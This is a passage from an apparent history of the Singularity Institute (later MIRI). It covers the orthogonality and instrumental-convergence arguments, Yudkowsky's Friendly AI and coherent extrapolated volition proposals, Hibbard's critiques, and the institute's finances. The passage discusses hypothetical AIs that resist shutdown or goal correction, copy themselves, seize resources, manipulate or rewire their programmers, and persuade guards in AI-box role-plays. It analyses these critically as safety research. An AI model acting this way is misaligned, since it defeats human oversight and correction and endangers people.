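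The AI researcher Shane Legg raised two difficulties in a comment on that post. He thought that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss something important. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody else would get there first. Another commenter replied that getting there faster is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. That is a fair answer to the worry about speed, but it does not help anyone study the safety of a machine whose design they do not know.

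### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky and others have stated the resulting argument in several ways. Its main parts were in place by 2008, although the name "orthogonality thesis" dates from 2012:

1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival.
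3. Fast self-improvement: an AI that can redesign itself may become far more capable than people before they can correct it.
4. A narrow target: people would find only a small share of the possible goals acceptable, and designers are unlikely to hit one by luck.

The conclusion is that the first AI to improve itself in this way will probably destroy humanity, whatever its builders intended, unless somebody has already worked out how to give it safe goals.

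The argument needs all four premises. If orthogonality is false, the AI might correct its own goals, as Yudkowsky had expected in 1998. If the AI has no use for extra resources, it could pursue a strange goal without harming anyone. If improvement is slow, people may have time to notice mistakes and fix them. If most goals are acceptable, a careless designer may still get a good result. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the AI will pursue some goal consistently, which people often fail to do.

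Bostrom took much the same position on the first premise in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as he had on the mailing list. He argued that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily do it better than people, but its designers would still have to specify its original motivations. His example was a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

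Yudkowsky used a thought experiment about Gandhi to explain why a machine would not outgrow such a goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. In 1998, Yudkowsky had thought that an arbitrary goal might drop out each time an AI rewrote its mind. Now he thought that the AI would use its current goals to judge each change, and would reject any change that removed them. The argument applies only to minds that can modify themselves precisely. A clumsier mind might lose its goals by accident, whether they were good or bad.

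The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the second premise in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. He began by arguing that, without special precautions, even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

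If the robot's only goal is to win chess games, a plan that keeps it running will usually score higher than one that doesn't, because it can't win while it is switched off. It has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would let it look further ahead. It also has a reason to improve its own program and to stop people changing its goal, because a later version that no longer cared about chess would win fewer games. Omohundro also argued that such systems would try to make their preferences consistent. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can give up resources in each exchange and end up where it started.

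Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, so he was not claiming that every AI must have them. He supported the claim with reasoning, not experiments. An AI with a reason to want something also does not always have good reason to take it. If the robot would probably lose a fight with its owners, it will win more games by cooperating with them. The drives threaten humanity only if the machine is very powerful, and the argument relies on fast self-improvement to make it so. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were already arguing about fast self-improvement in October 2000, and Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated it at length.

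The fourth premise is the least exact, because nobody knows how to count possible goals. The main evidence for it is that people find it hard to say what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute, quoted an early warning from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that human goals are ambiguous, and that with very powerful machines "the slightest accident of careless design" could put the machines' goals ahead of ours. People fill in what a speaker forgot to mention when asking for something, but a machine that maximises a written goal may not, which was the problem with Wiener's war game.

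### The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Yudkowsky presented these ideas to an academic audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited the book for Oxford University Press. The chapter treats AI as a possible catastrophe and a possible solution to other dangers. Yudkowsky spends much of it warning readers against imagining an AI as a kind of person. He argues that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so we can infer little about what a machine would do from what people would do in its place.

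The chapter distinguishes two ways to fail. A technical failure happens when an AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does. A philosophical failure happens when they try to build the wrong thing, so that even success would not benefit humanity. Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure was an AI that imposes communism, which many honest and intelligent people had supported with good intentions. He thought the mistake would be to program a means instead of an end, because the AI could not reconsider the decision when it learned how communism worked in practice. He acknowledged that one project could fail in both ways and that the two were not sharply distinct.

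He illustrated technical failure with a story about tanks. The US Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then correctly classified another 100 that they had held back. But when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

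Nobody has traced this story to a real event. Yudkowsky himself noted that it might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many versions with conflicting details and concluded that it was probably an urban legend. The most likely origin is a meeting in the 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered a speaker there describing a network that detected tanks, and he suggested from the audience that it might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If so, the story began as an objection to a talk rather than the discovery of a failed military system. The chapter's point still holds because the mistake is common in machine learning, but the story is not evidence for it.

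Yudkowsky used the tank example to criticise Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky imagined such a machine filling the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. In *Magical Categories*, he quoted Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would never be fooled by such pictures.

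That does not answer Yudkowsky, because a machine could recognise that a picture is not a happy person and still prefer the picture, if its training had taught it to value the way smiles look. Smiling faces and happy people nearly always occur together in the training examples, so the examples alone don't determine which of the two the machine will learn to value. The example shows that designers can't rely on a machine's intelligence to solve this problem for them, though it doesn't prove the problem insoluble, and Hibbard could fairly reply that better training might separate the two.

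Vinge had doubted that people could keep a superintelligence locked up. Between 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky tested this in five role-plays. He played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer to release it, succeeding in the first three and failing in the last two. He never published the transcripts, so nobody else can check what persuaded the three volunteers. Five games with volunteers who knew that no real AI was involved are also very weak evidence of whether people could contain one.

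### Objections to orthogonality

People who reject the argument's conclusion may still accept part of its first premise. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps he denied, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the premise too full of jargon to judge. It included the phrase "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must have some motivation to do it.

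*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a generally intelligent AI would come to realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and suffering is bad. On this view, working out how to achieve a goal is only one part of being rational, and expecting an AI to be good at that part alone is no more reasonable than expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes. It draws a parallel with humans, who evolved to reproduce but whose general ability to reason also let them discover morality. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1998.

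The usual reply is that a machine could know every moral truth and still not care. A chess program given a complete list of moral facts would play the same moves unless its makers connected the list to how it chooses moves. A moral internalist can answer that such a program would not really understand what it knew, or would not be fully rational. But the argument assumes only that a machine is very good at achieving its aims, and such a machine would be just as dangerous if it did not count as rational. The comparison with evolution is not very reassuring either, because people developed sympathy as social animals, which an AI need not be. And if people did come to value things that evolution had not selected for, an AI might also come to value things that its makers never intended.

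Another objection is that real minds do not keep their goals separate from everything else. Yudkowsky himself held this view in February 1999, and thought superintelligences would pay little attention to the goals they started with. In the later picture of an optimization process, a designer can change U and leave everything else alone, but nobody can do that to a person. Orthogonality does not strictly require this separation, because it is only the claim that minds with many different goals are possible. The objection is stronger against the argument about Gandhi's pill, because a mind whose goals are mixed up with its beliefs and habits may have no clear way to check whether a change to itself would preserve those goals.

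Goertzel, the institute's former research director, was still contesting the orthogonality thesis in 2026. He called it "very dishonest and misleading" in a conversation with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He thought a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values with high probability, even if it started out nasty, but admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this and not quite succeeded. When Shapira suggested that agents with different goals could come into conflict because they share one world, Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe.

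His complaint makes most sense as one about probability. A thesis about which minds are possible doesn't show which ones people are likely to build, and engineers do not pick goals at random from all the possible ones. To get from possible to likely, the institute's argument relies on the claim that the right goals are a narrow target, and in 2008 it had only thought experiments to show how narrow. Those are enough to undermine Yudkowsky's confidence in 1998 that a superintelligence would end up with the right goals, but they are much weaker support for the claim that disaster is the probable result. By his own account, Goertzel has not established the opposing claim that compassionate values would win.

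He also told Shapira that humanity may meet "an unpleasant end" unless somebody builds a beneficial general intelligence soon. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for hurrying in 1999, but abandoned it once he decided that the machine itself could cause the disaster.

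## Designs for an AI with safe goals

If a superintelligence will not discover the right goals for itself, someone has to supply them. Yudkowsky made two proposals. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is mostly about how an AI should hold its goals so that people can correct them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about what the goals should be and whose wishes should decide them.

### How to hold a goal that might be wrong

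In April 2001 Yudkowsky circulated an "open commentary" version of *Creating Friendly AI* on a mailing list. Version 1.0, which was nearly as long as a book, followed on 15 June. In it, he ruled out any design that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would fail as the AI became smarter. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force. The AI therefore had to want its programmers to fix their mistakes.

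Yudkowsky summed up Friendliness for human readers as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he didn't expect a young AI to understand that. He knew that sceptics could attack any one-paragraph definition with cases like Bostrom's machine that kills everyone to solve a mathematical problem. He replied that such an objection works only because everybody who hears it immediately recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly. People make such judgements with a lot of mental machinery that a short definition leaves out, and he hoped to build an AI that understood that machinery.

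The institute later called this problem the complexity of value. It argued that what people care about has many parts and can't be reduced to a simple rule, so an AI that lacks one part may produce a terrible result by pursuing the others. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with all human values except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

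The 2001 design starts from the difference between supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, and subgoals, which it values only because they lead to something else. For example, a person opens the car door to get into the car, and gets into the car to drive to work. If an outcome has a desirability of 14.81, an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to it has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the AI learns that the event doesn't lead to the outcome, the event loses that value. An AI that wants a wet sponge and thinks fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire, but it will stop when it learns that fire doesn't make sponges wet.

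Better knowledge doesn't remove a mistaken supergoal in the same way, and an AI would protect a mistaken supergoal just as it would protect a good one. An AI with three supergoals would refuse to let its programmers delete one, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

Yudkowsky's solution was "external reference semantics". The AI treats its written goals as its best current description, possibly mistaken, of something outside itself called Friendliness. It treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about Friendliness. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the AI gives the plan an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly.

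He worked through an example in which the AI is 90 per cent sure that X is Friendly. X could be one of its own goals. The AI imagines 100,000 possible worlds and considers what a programmer would say in each:

| | "X is Friendly" | "X is unFriendly" | Nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

A programmer then tells the AI that X is a mistake. That leaves 9,009 possible worlds, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that the goal was wrong and drops it. If the programmer had said nothing, the AI's confidence in X would have risen to about 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to comment on a bad goal than on a good one.

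The AI also has a reason to consult its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right goal by itself and a 90 per cent chance if it consults them. Preventing them from correcting it would therefore make it less likely to achieve Friendliness, whatever that turns out to be.

All this depends on how reliable the AI thinks the programmers are. In the table, they wrongly condemn only one Friendly goal in 10,000. If the AI thought they wrongly condemned one in ten, the same message would leave it only 50 per cent sure that X was a mistake. A young AI would have to take the programmers' word for their own reliability. Yudkowsky acknowledged this circularity and thought it harmless as long as the programmers were in fact reliable. He warned them never to exaggerate, because an AI that caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic might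 have to doubt nearly everything they had taught it.

He illustrated the dangers of simpler designs with a story about a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If its goal is fixed, it ignores his protests. If its highest goal is for him to be satisfied with its goals, it plans to rewire his brain. An AI with a better design accepts his correction, but transforms the American Midwest during the conversation. An AI with the best design stops to ask what he meant, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does much less harm than a disaster.

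### Repairing the programmers' own errors

Programmers can correct only the mistakes they notice. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to learn the causes of their moral judgements, which he called "shapers", as well as the judgements themselves. Suppose somebody proposes that an AI should give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames end in "p". Most people would reject this because they believe in equality and expect a reason for treating anyone differently. An AI that had learned those two shapers could judge a new case without asking the programmers.

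The AI could also find errors its programmers had missed. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A programmer from one party might tell the AI that driving on the left is right. The AI could trace this instruction to the wish for fewer accidents, check the facts, and have people drive on the right if that was safer.

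An "anchor" marks a judgement that the programmers can't fully explain. If the argument they gave for it turns out to be wrong, the AI looks for a better one rather than simply discarding the judgement, either by asking the programmers more questions or by studying how people think.

"Causal validity semantics" extends the same approach to the whole design. When somebody typing "friendly" hits "q" instead of "i", they delete the "q" because they didn't plan to type it. A bug in the AI's code, or a bad theory of Friendliness, likewise makes the AI different from the one the programmers meant to build. The AI should try to rewrite itself as the programmers would have written it without the mistake. If they later decided that causal validity semantics was itself a mistake, the AI should ideally remove that too.

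This approach relies on the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. But tracing the causes back far enough leads to a time before life, when there were no valid causes. The rule then seems to invalidate every goal, including the reason for following the rule. Yudkowsky argued that a rule that eliminates everything also eliminates itself, and that the AI should use its principles as a whole to judge each part. He admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

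He also didn't want the result to depend on who the programmers were. He divided the human mind into features nearly everyone shares, abilities that people have in different degrees, and personal beliefs and memories. The AI would leave out its programmers' personal beliefs and memories and combine the other two parts across all of humanity. He thought selfish wishes would largely cancel out because each person favours somebody different, while altruistic wishes would reinforce each other. A majority would settle basic questions of fairness. If 95 per cent of people preferred equal shares, the other 5 per cent could not change the result by each demanding the whole solar system.

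This is a hopeful guess about human psychology, and Yudkowsky offered no data to support it. Some harsh impulses might not cancel out. For example, many people want wrongdoers to suffer, and they often agree about who the wrongdoers are.

Yudkowsky wrote the book while he was changing his mind about morality. He said that he had relied entirely on the possibility that morality was objective for a year or two, but now considered it only one possibility and wanted an AI that could cope either way. He still hoped that different teams would end up with the same Friendly AI. In 1998 he had expected intelligence alone to lead superintelligences to the same goals, but by 2001 he thought they would probably also need some correct moral content to start from. He called his conclusions very tentative and expected to correct them.

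### The guidelines and Hibbard's rival design

The institute published its *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* together with the book. The Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky* compares them to the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology. The SIAI guidelines recommended features for AI projects to adopt, including some that developers might soon need if they wanted to make their systems Friendly later. One recommendation was that an AI should model the process that created it and judge which parts of that process were valid.

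In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the institute had not rigorously defined the words its guidelines depended on, such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a company could define them to suit itself. He also pointed out that only a superintelligence could combine the minds of humanity as the guidelines required, so the programmers would have to choose the AI's values until one existed. He expected companies to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to win regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

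Yudkowsky agreed that the book was "confessedly incomplete". A working theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical objects, the AI's sensory information and computations it knew how to perform. But he rejected the political argument. He described people fighting over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because he thought that anyone who tried to build an AI for profit or military power lacked the understanding to control it and would destroy the world by accident.

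Yudkowsky added that anyone who could give an AI any values at all could give it values that fairly represented humanity. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that they would choose to. He found it hard to believe that a person with such deep understanding would use it for something "so small and mean". Hibbard had warned against this kind of trust in individuals. Yudkowsky also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch. By that standard, the institute's guidelines were of little use to researchers who lacked that understanding.

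In 2001, Hibbard proposed making human happiness the machine's goal. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness, then build this ability into more intelligent machines as an innate emotion, rewarding the machines when people were happy and penalising them when people were unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so they could aim for more than whatever made people smile at that moment. Hibbard compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which begins with simple things like warmth, milk and smiles and grows much richer.

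This approach gave a young AI definite values to start with, which Yudkowsky's book did not. It also relied on machine learning, which researchers already used, though for nothing nearly as ambitious.

In a June 2006 message, Yudkowsky explained why he didn't think training would stop a machine trained to value smiles from filling the galaxy with pictures of smiling faces. A young machine can't do that, so its trainers never get the chance to teach it not to. By the time it can, the pictures will vastly outnumber any frowning people, so if its learned measure counts the pictures as smiles, people's disapproval will hardly affect the total.

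Hibbard had already answered that he had never proposed the kind of neural network in the tank story. He also pointed to a newer design from 2004, in which machines kept learning what happiness looked like. One set of learning processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and its reward would be the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as the reward.

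The newer design is an improvement because people could go on correcting the machine's idea of happiness. But only those it already recognised as people could correct it, so an early mistake about who counts could go uncorrected. The machine might also learn that the easiest way to get people's agreement is to change the people, like the AI that planned to rewire its programmer's brain. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old and new designs, but he offered to add a footnote to his chapter linking to Hibbard's reply, and the published version has one.

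The two sides later came closer together. In April 2012 Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, began a public discussion, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, by asking Hibbard what they agreed on (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012). According to Hibbard's online list of his work, in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he published a paper that May on machines that deceive themselves to get a reward. He proposed that an AI should value what happens in its model of the world, so that it would gain nothing by tampering with its own senses. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2001 between Friendliness itself and the AI's idea of it. In September 2012 Hibbard posted a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. That December the institute gave another of his papers a prize for AI safety, and he became one of its research associates.

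### Coherent extrapolated volition

In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that it would be wrong to build today's values permanently into an AI, because people of the future would probably find them barbaric. At the start of the twentieth century, he wrote, neither women nor black people could vote in the United States. For his next proposal, he already wanted a "fair, species-representative method" that would leave room for moral growth.

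*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which the institute released in May 2004 as "Collective Volition", begins with the difference between what people choose and what they want. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and you choose box A because you think the diamond is there. If it is in box B, then in a sense you want box B. Yudkowsky called this deeper wish your volition. A helpful machine that knew where the diamond was would give you box B.

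The AI would apply the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. It would observe people, model their minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The last condition matters because people change their minds by living and arguing with others as well as by learning facts. The AI would also have to judge how far each prediction was from anything the person would recognise today, how uncertain it was, and how much the person's wishes contradicted each other.

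The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky thought it should consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear objection from 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI from doing something than to get it to act. If people would strongly regret a step, the AI should hold back, but it should need much better evidence before taking a step that nobody alive could understand. Where people's wishes still conflicted, the AI would leave them to sort things out themselves.

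The proposal can be written in symbols. Let mᵢ be the mind of person i, E the process that extrapolates it, and C the process that finds agreement between the results. The AI's utility function would then be:

U = C(E(m₁), E(m₂), …, E(mₙ))

Yudkowsky described what E and C should be like, but not precisely enough for a programmer to write either. E would need a detailed model of each mind, a rule for which facts and arguments to give it and in what order, and a way to tell improvement from mere change. C would need a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Builders would also have to make an AI pursue U reliably while it rewrote itself. The proposal was therefore a statement of aim, and Yudkowsky describes it on his website as a stab at saying what people might want from a Friendly AI "if we had the technical knowledge to build one".

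Hibbard (2005), in *SIAI CV critique*, credited the new theory with no longer relying on undefined words such as "valid" and "mistaken". But much of the difficulty now lay in E. "Knew more" is fairly clear, but "more like the people they wished to be" is less so, because a religious believer and an atheist may both want to become wiser while having very different ideas of wisdom. Hibbard also complained that the institute still ignored politics. He read the institute as saying that designers with good and evil intentions were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI, and he could not find what it wanted people to do instead.

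### Whose wishes count, and who agreed?

Yudkowsky proposed to extrapolate the wishes of all living humans. Choosing whose wishes to include is an important moral decision, and the designers make it before the extrapolation begins. Yudkowsky's choice leaves out animals and people not yet born, though the AI's actions might affect both for billions of years. A defender can reply that many people already care about animals and future generations, and would probably care more if they knew more, so the AI would protect them because people wanted it to. But nothing else in the proposal would protect animals if human sympathy ran out. Including animals directly would also be difficult, since somebody would have to decide how much a chicken's wishes count against a person's.

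People's wishes might also fail to converge. Someone who hears the best arguments for one religion first might end up with different values from someone who hears the best arguments against it first, even if both eventually hear all of them. Yudkowsky's main protection is that the AI does nothing where people disagree, so a failure to converge would not by itself cause a disaster, but it might make the AI useless. That could be fatal if humanity needed the AI to prevent a war or stop a dangerous AI. Nobody has carried out the extrapolation, even for one person, so there is no direct evidence of how much people would agree.

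Even complete agreement would not settle whether people had consented. In a 2026 conversation with Shapira, Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, argued that Yudkowsky had never asked himself whether it was acceptable to take over the world by creating the Singularity. She said he wanted his team to build an AI and then carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop others from building a dangerous one, and she called this a coup. Shapira thought that coherent extrapolated volition already included enough consent, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got further.

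Shapira's defence is reasonable for what the AI would do after its launch, because everybody's wishes would count and strong objections could stop it. If people would object on reflection to an AI running their lives, it ought to stay out of them. But Elmore was also asking who decides to switch the machine on. Even a surgeon who is sure that a conscious patient would agree to an operation has to ask first. Yudkowsky did suggest a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the AI's predicted result and veto it, but that would not mean humanity had consented to the launch.

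The secrecy of the 1999 plan also supports Elmore's account of Yudkowsky's early intentions. Nobody can test Shapira's guess about what Yudkowsky would have done later, because the institute never came close to launching an AI.

### What Yudkowsky gave up, and what came back

By 2006 Yudkowsky had rejected *Creating Friendly AI*. He told Hibbard that he had moved on to different approaches and higher standards, and that he considered the book "a legitimate example of what not to do". On his website, he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier obsolete and describes his new aim as a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying. In their later summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues still gave Friendly AI as the goal, but the institute no longer tried to achieve it with shapers and anchors.

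Some of the book's ideas reappeared in other forms. Under causal validity semantics, the AI tries to work out what its programmers would have wanted if they had made no mistakes, and coherent extrapolated volition applies much the same idea to all of humanity. In 2015, researchers at the institute and elsewhere took up the problem of an AI that resists correction again in a paper on "corrigibility", meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Hibbard liked Russell's book, partly because he thought it vindicated his own prize-winning paper.

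An AI that accepts correction because it is uncertain about its goals will do so only while it has enough doubt left. In Yudkowsky's table, the AI starts out 90 per cent sure that X is Friendly, and one message from a programmer changes its mind. If it started out 99.99 per cent sure and trusted the programmer just as much, the same message would leave it about 53 per cent sure, and it could decide to keep the goal.

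## How the institute found money, an audience and researchers

For its first three and a half years, the institute had one full-time employee, Yudkowsky. By 2013 its yearly income was $1.7 million. A few rich donors supplied much of the money. Many newcomers first heard of the institute through Yudkowsky's essays, most of which were about how to reason rather than about AI.

### From the founders' money to Thiel's

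Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the institute's early work. From April 2001, other people could donate by cheque, credit card or PayPal (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky received research grants instead of a salary until 2005. The best guide to this period is *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), for which Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no position at the institute, went through its tax returns to decide whether to donate. According to the returns, no public funds went into Yudkowsky's grants because he was also an officer. The money most likely came from the Atkinses, though Reinhart does not say so.

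In March 2004 the institute hired Tyler Emerson as executive director. His interests were non-profit management and fundraising, which nobody at the institute had yet done full time. Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director a month later. The May issue of *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a newsletter the institute sent every other month, listed recent donors, advertised work for volunteers and announced a challenge grant. A Canadian branch opened the same year so that donors there could claim tax relief. The results were modest at first, with that year's fundraising drive bringing in $35,000.

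The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. By the end of the year it had the support of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had become an investor. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. Donors gave the full amount, so the institute received $200,000, nearly six times what it had raised in the 2004 drive. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford as the intended uses of the money. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the matching period ended.

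The move probably helped, because Thiel and many other technology investors worked in the Bay Area. The effect of the matching offer is less clear. A match doubles the effect of a small gift only if the sponsor would otherwise have kept the money, and Thiel went on giving to the institute without one. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, for a total of $323,000.

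Reinhart found that Thiel and a few others provided most of the institute's revenue. He had expected many small donations from futurism enthusiasts, and he wanted the institute to broaden its support. In February 2011 the institute's staff gave Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell rough figures for the previous year (Karnofsky, 2011). They had raised between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000, or between a third and a half, came from Thiel. The institute's 2010 tax return shows a higher total income, about $915,000, which would put Thiel's share closer to a quarter, although the two periods do not match exactly.

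By then the institute had found a second major supporter, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype. He and Edwin Evans, a businessman who later chaired the institute's board, offered to match donations up to $125,000 between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. In a phone call in May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Tallinn said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He considered this its most important contribution by far, and admitted that he knew little about its research.

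The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one. That was more checking than most donors do, but the search was short and limited to one area, and the staff who described it were pleased with the result. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 distinct donors since the founding. Ten of them, including the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn and Evans, have given at least $500,000 each.

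### Income, spending and staff

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in its database of American non-profits, gives full totals from 2010 onwards. The earlier entries in the table below are partial and come from Reinhart, the fundraising drives and what the staff told Karnofsky. A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure. From 2010, the pay figure is the sum of executive compensation and other salaries in the tax returns.

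| Year | Income | Spending | Staff or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | — | — | 1 full-time |
| 2004 | At least $35,000 | — | 2 full-time |
| 2005 | — | About $72,000 on programmes | — |
| 2006 | Most of the $200,000 from Thiel's challenge | — | Officers start to receive salaries |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | At least $101,577 | — |
| 2008 | Less than spending | More than income | — |
| 2009 | $631,794 | — | — |
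| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $201,200 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $320,630; 4 full-time in February |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $428,321 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $301,389 |

The figure for 2005 is particularly uncertain. According to Reinhart, the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but its return for that year gives $95,105. The difference of $70,179 is close to the $72,000 the institute reported for programmes in 2005, so he suspected somebody had left most of those expenses out of the main accounts. Later returns add up, and he did not think any money was missing.

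The institute's income first passed $1 million in 2012. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that one or two projects would need up to that amount. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team and theory. They had neither yet, and they said they had no immediate plans for more money.

Salaries were low for the Bay Area. In early 2011 Yudkowsky earned around $80,000, Michael Vassar $60,000, Amy Willey $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. The institute's tax return for 2009 had listed $95,000 for Yudkowsky, who said the payroll company had mistakenly included his first month's pay for 2010. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer in private industry, and worried about the cost of hiring more researchers of the standard the institute wanted.

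The institute ran a surplus in most years but had little in reserve. At the end of 2010, its net assets were enough for about eight months of spending at that year's rate. By the end of 2013, they were enough for two and a half years. The improvement came partly from higher donations and partly from a sharp fall in spending after the institute gave up its conference.

### Vassar's presidency and the theft

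Emerson stepped down early in 2009, and Michael Vassar announced in February that he was the institute's president. That September Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, began an administrative internship. In November she noticed discrepancies in the accounts, and the institute discovered that a former contractor had been embezzling from it. An early police report put the loss at $51,000, but the institute eventually reported $118,803 on its tax return. This was more than Thiel had put into the matching challenge and almost a fifth of the institute's gross receipts for 2009.

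The institute went to court and recovered some of the money. It made Willey its chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April. As an intern, Willey had found in about two months what the people running the institute had missed, which suggests that nobody had been checking the accounts properly. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes his later comment that he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate because he could see the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". The institute made him executive director seven months after he arrived. Two interns had become senior officers in less than a year, partly because there were so few people to choose from.

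Vassar's interests went well beyond AI. In February 2011 he was working on a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would work out what the research showed on popular but confusing subjects such as diet. He hoped the panel would be useful in itself and also show that some people are better than others at making sense of the world. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books on rationality. Salamon was working with the researcher Carl Shulman to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, and Willey ran the office.

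None of the four full-time employees worked mainly on how to give an AI stable goals. The staff told Karnofsky that the theoretical groundwork for Friendly AI was one of their main areas of work, but the people they described as working on it at the time were visiting fellows, most of whom received only room and board. More money had made the organisation larger but had done little for Friendly AI theory. Vassar left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that sold personalised medical research to wealthy clients. Tallinn was involved, and Thiel provided $500,000.

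### The Singularity Summits

The institute's most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that it started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the Singularity. Its speakers came from many fields:

| Year | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Nick Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the environmentalist Bill McKibben |
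| 2007 | San Francisco | The roboticist Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig of Google, Steve Omohundro |
| 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner of Intel, the investor Esther Dyson |
| 2009 | New York | The philosopher David Chalmers, Robin Hanson, the physicist Stephen Wolfram |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of the AI company DeepMind |
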